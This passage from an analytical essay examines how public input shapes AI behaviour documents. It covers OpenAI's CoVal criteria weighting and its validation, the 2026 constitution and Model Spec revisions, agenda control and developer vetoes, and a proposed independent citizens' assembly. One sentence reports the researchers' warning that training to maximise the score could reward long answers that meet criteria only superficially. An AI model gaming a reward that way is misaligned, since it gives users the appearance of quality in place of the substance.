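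Suppose 16 people rate "recommend a doctor" at 5 on average, and one person writes "list the warning signs" and rates it 10.

| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Sum of ratings | CoVal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a doctor | 16 | 5 | 80 | 10 |
| List the warning signs | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The two criteria contribute equally. If one of the 16 raises their rating by 4 points, the mean rises by 0.25 and the contribution by 0.5. If the lone author lowers their rating by 4 points, the contribution falls by 4. The author therefore has eight times the influence for a change of the same size, even though the formula does not use raters' identities.

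An idea's effect also depends on whether OpenAI had already listed it. If "recommend a doctor" is one of the six listed criteria, the 16 people's support for it adds 10 to the score. If it isn't, and each of them writes it separately and rates it 5, it appears as 16 criteria that add 80 in total. People who write more criteria also gain influence, which favours those with more time or confidence.

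The full dataset keeps these overlapping and conflicting criteria. A shorter version, CoVal-core, merges duplicates and keeps up to four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen by average rating. Hitzig and colleagues say that CoVal-core often reflects "the biases of dominant perspectives" among the participants. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full version includes one criterion to give relevant Islamic context and another to leave out religious commentary. CoVal-core contains neither, but it does include criteria for a neutral tone and a mention of gender equality.

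To validate the scores, the researchers asked 982 people, 297 of them new, to rank three responses to each of up to 20 prompts. When two responses had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores were better at predicting the whole crowd's average ranking, because averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals. The full version matched the crowd's order for 75% of pairs, and the short version for 76%.

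This test can't show what CoVal-core loses by dropping minority views, because any version that captures the dominant preferences will predict the crowd's average well, even if it ignores everyone else. The test was also easier than it might have been, because the researchers had rewritten one of the three responses to satisfy criteria from the full version. On the participants' original rankings, which compared four different responses, the figures were only 61% and 58%.

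The researchers present CoVal as a tool for research and diagnosis, not as a set of rules for OpenAI's models. They warn that training a model to maximise the score could reward long answers that meet the criteria only superficially. They say there is "no single 'correct' way to aggregate preferences", and recommend reporting results under alternative weights or for separate subgroups when people are divided.

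### Who wrote the 2026 documents

Neither company used a public vote to write the documents that now guide its models. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which replaced the list of principles with a long explanation of the character and values the company hopes Claude will have. Anthropic staff wrote it and asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments. The reviewers had no votes, so their influence depended on whether they persuaded the staff. Such a document would be harder to produce with Polis, because people can vote on separate statements much more easily than on a continuous argument.

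Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group of staff from several departments approves the final text, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). The company says many changes since 2024 have come from public feedback, which it collects through forms, published criticism and studies like the one described above.

OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. CNA reports that the new version has five core values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) explains that, under the first value, OpenAI writes the document and sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users guide the model within what remains. OpenAI invited comments on the values and trade-offs, and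 said it would use them, along with research and evidence from real use, to improve the document.

An open invitation to comment doesn't assign weights to people's comments. OpenAI's staff decide which comments make good arguments, and one that does might change the text even if ten thousand identical comments have no effect. Commenters are also likely to be people who already follow the company closely, which is a problem if Wodak is right that equality requires more than an opportunity to take part.

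The revision reduced the number of questions that need one answer for everybody. Infobae reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed guidance on style because it thinks a model's responses should adapt to each user. If the 60 and the 40 disagree only about tone, each group can now get what it wants. But somebody still has to decide what counts as style. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that the deletions included a section telling the model to love humanity, which he doesn't consider a matter of style. He also notes that the Spec remains the only source of instructions at the highest level of authority.

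### Setting the questions

A sponsor can control a result by choosing the order in which options are put to a vote, even if every ballot counts the same. Among the 23 voters from the first section, one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Suppose the sponsor holds a vote between two options and then a vote between the winner and the remaining option. If B faces C first, B wins and then loses to A. Starting with A against B makes C the final winner, and starting with A against C makes B the final winner.

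This power doesn't require a cycle. In 1978 the economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal analysed votes in which one party proposes a change and everyone else can only accept it or keep things as they are. Take the five contributors from an earlier section, whose ideal levels of caution are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. If they could propose any level, 5 would beat every alternative. But suppose the model is at 9, and the developer wants 2 and asks only whether to move from 9 to 2. The contributors at 2, 4 and 5 accept because 2 is closer than 9 to what they want, so the developer gets the level it wants by three votes to two.

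Anthropic's and OpenAI's choices of questions limited what participants could change, though nothing suggests that either company chose them to get a particular result. OpenAI's participants ranked responses that its models had generated, so the rankings couldn't show whether everyone would have preferred a different one. Participants could say so in their written explanations, which the researchers read. Polis gave people more control because they wrote most of the statements themselves, but the consultation covered only the principles for a chatbot. Huang and colleagues note that it didn't address public input into a developer's organisational or governance decisions, which would include whether to release a model.

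### Approving the answers

The earlier measure of voting power shows how much having the final say matters. Suppose 1,001 participants vote by majority on a change to a model, and everyone, including the developer, is equally likely to favour or oppose it.

| Developer's power | Chance that one participant decides the outcome | Chance that the developer decides it |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the vote is binding | 2.5% | 0% |
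| Can block a change but not impose one | 1.3% | 50% |
| Can adopt or reject anything | 0% | 100% |

With a veto, the developer has about 40 times the power of any participant. If the vote is only advice, participants have no voting power, even if their votes are weighted equally. Recruiting more people wouldn't change this, although the developer would learn more precisely what the public thinks.

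Both companies' consultations were advisory, so the last row applies. Participants could still persuade the companies. OpenAI changed its Spec after its study, and Anthropic adopted the principle on disability rights. In the terms of *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, participants supplied evidence about what people want but had no authority.

Developers give several reasons for not binding themselves to the results. OpenAI's participants judged one prompt at a time, so they weren't asked to consider what would happen if a permissive rule applied to millions of people. A rule that looks harmless in one conversation may allow mass political manipulation, or may require a model to judge a user's intentions when it can't do so reliably. OpenAI considered both risks in its review.

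Another reason is that the samples are small and unrepresentative. Hitzig and colleagues point out that a response with a perfect score would probably carry some of the biases of the people surveyed. Huang and colleagues do not claim that their participants speak for the American public. If 1,000 people could bind a company, they would make rules for a vast number of users who never chose them. But a company's staff are an even smaller and less representative group, so this is a better argument for improving the sample than for leaving the decision with the staff.

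Responsibility is a stronger argument for letting the developer decide. Anthropic's 2026 constitution gives the company's official processes the final say when safety is at issue. It says this is because current laws and norms make the company responsible for training and overseeing Claude, not because Anthropic has any special wisdom. Unlike a survey panel, the company can be sued or fined if a rule hurts someone. US law may also make it hard to force a developer to give up control. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (2026), by Nicolas McMullan and Kevin Frazier, argues that regulating the contents of AI constitutions runs into the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

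These reasons justify a veto over dangerous or unlawful changes. They are much weaker for questions such as how blunt an assistant should be by default, where a mistake is easy to reverse. They also don't justify letting the company choose the questions as well as veto the answers. Himmelreich's doubt about whether participation is worth the time and money would apply to many binding consultations. But the companies have already paid for the consultations they ran, and promising to follow the results on low-risk questions would cost little more.

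### An assembly that no developer controls

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs, propose taking the consultation away from developers and giving it to a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. They wrote in September 2026, days after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control its pace.

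Citizens' assemblies usually choose their members by lot, a method Landemore defended in *Open Democracy* (2020). In a pure lottery, everyone has the same chance of a seat, so an assembly of 200 people drawn from the whole world would have about 36 members from India, 34 from China and 8 from the United States. The lottery gives people an equal chance of influence but not an equal amount. Members can hear evidence and argue with one another, so each has far more influence than a survey participant, while people outside the assembly have none.

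Random selection doesn't guarantee that every group has a member. A group that makes up 1% of the world's population would have no seats in about 13% of such assemblies. People can also decline, and those who accept may differ from those who don't. Organisers often correct for this with quotas, but then they again have to choose which groups to recognise.

Landemore and Tang compare the AI race to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and chases hares only for fear that the others will. On this view, companies and governments would rather slow down together than race, but each doubts that its rivals will keep to an agreement. They therefore need verification and a witness that all sides trust. Evaluators whom the companies engage and who apply the companies' own risk thresholds can't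 be that witness.

The same objection applies to a survey in which the developer picks the participants and the questions. An independent assembly would avoid it, but its independence also leaves it with no direct power over the companies. Landemore and Tang answer that a stag hunt calls for assurance, not coercion. That works if Washington and Beijing both prefer a shared slowdown to winning the race. If either would rather win, a trusted witness could report that it was racing but couldn't give it a reason to stop.
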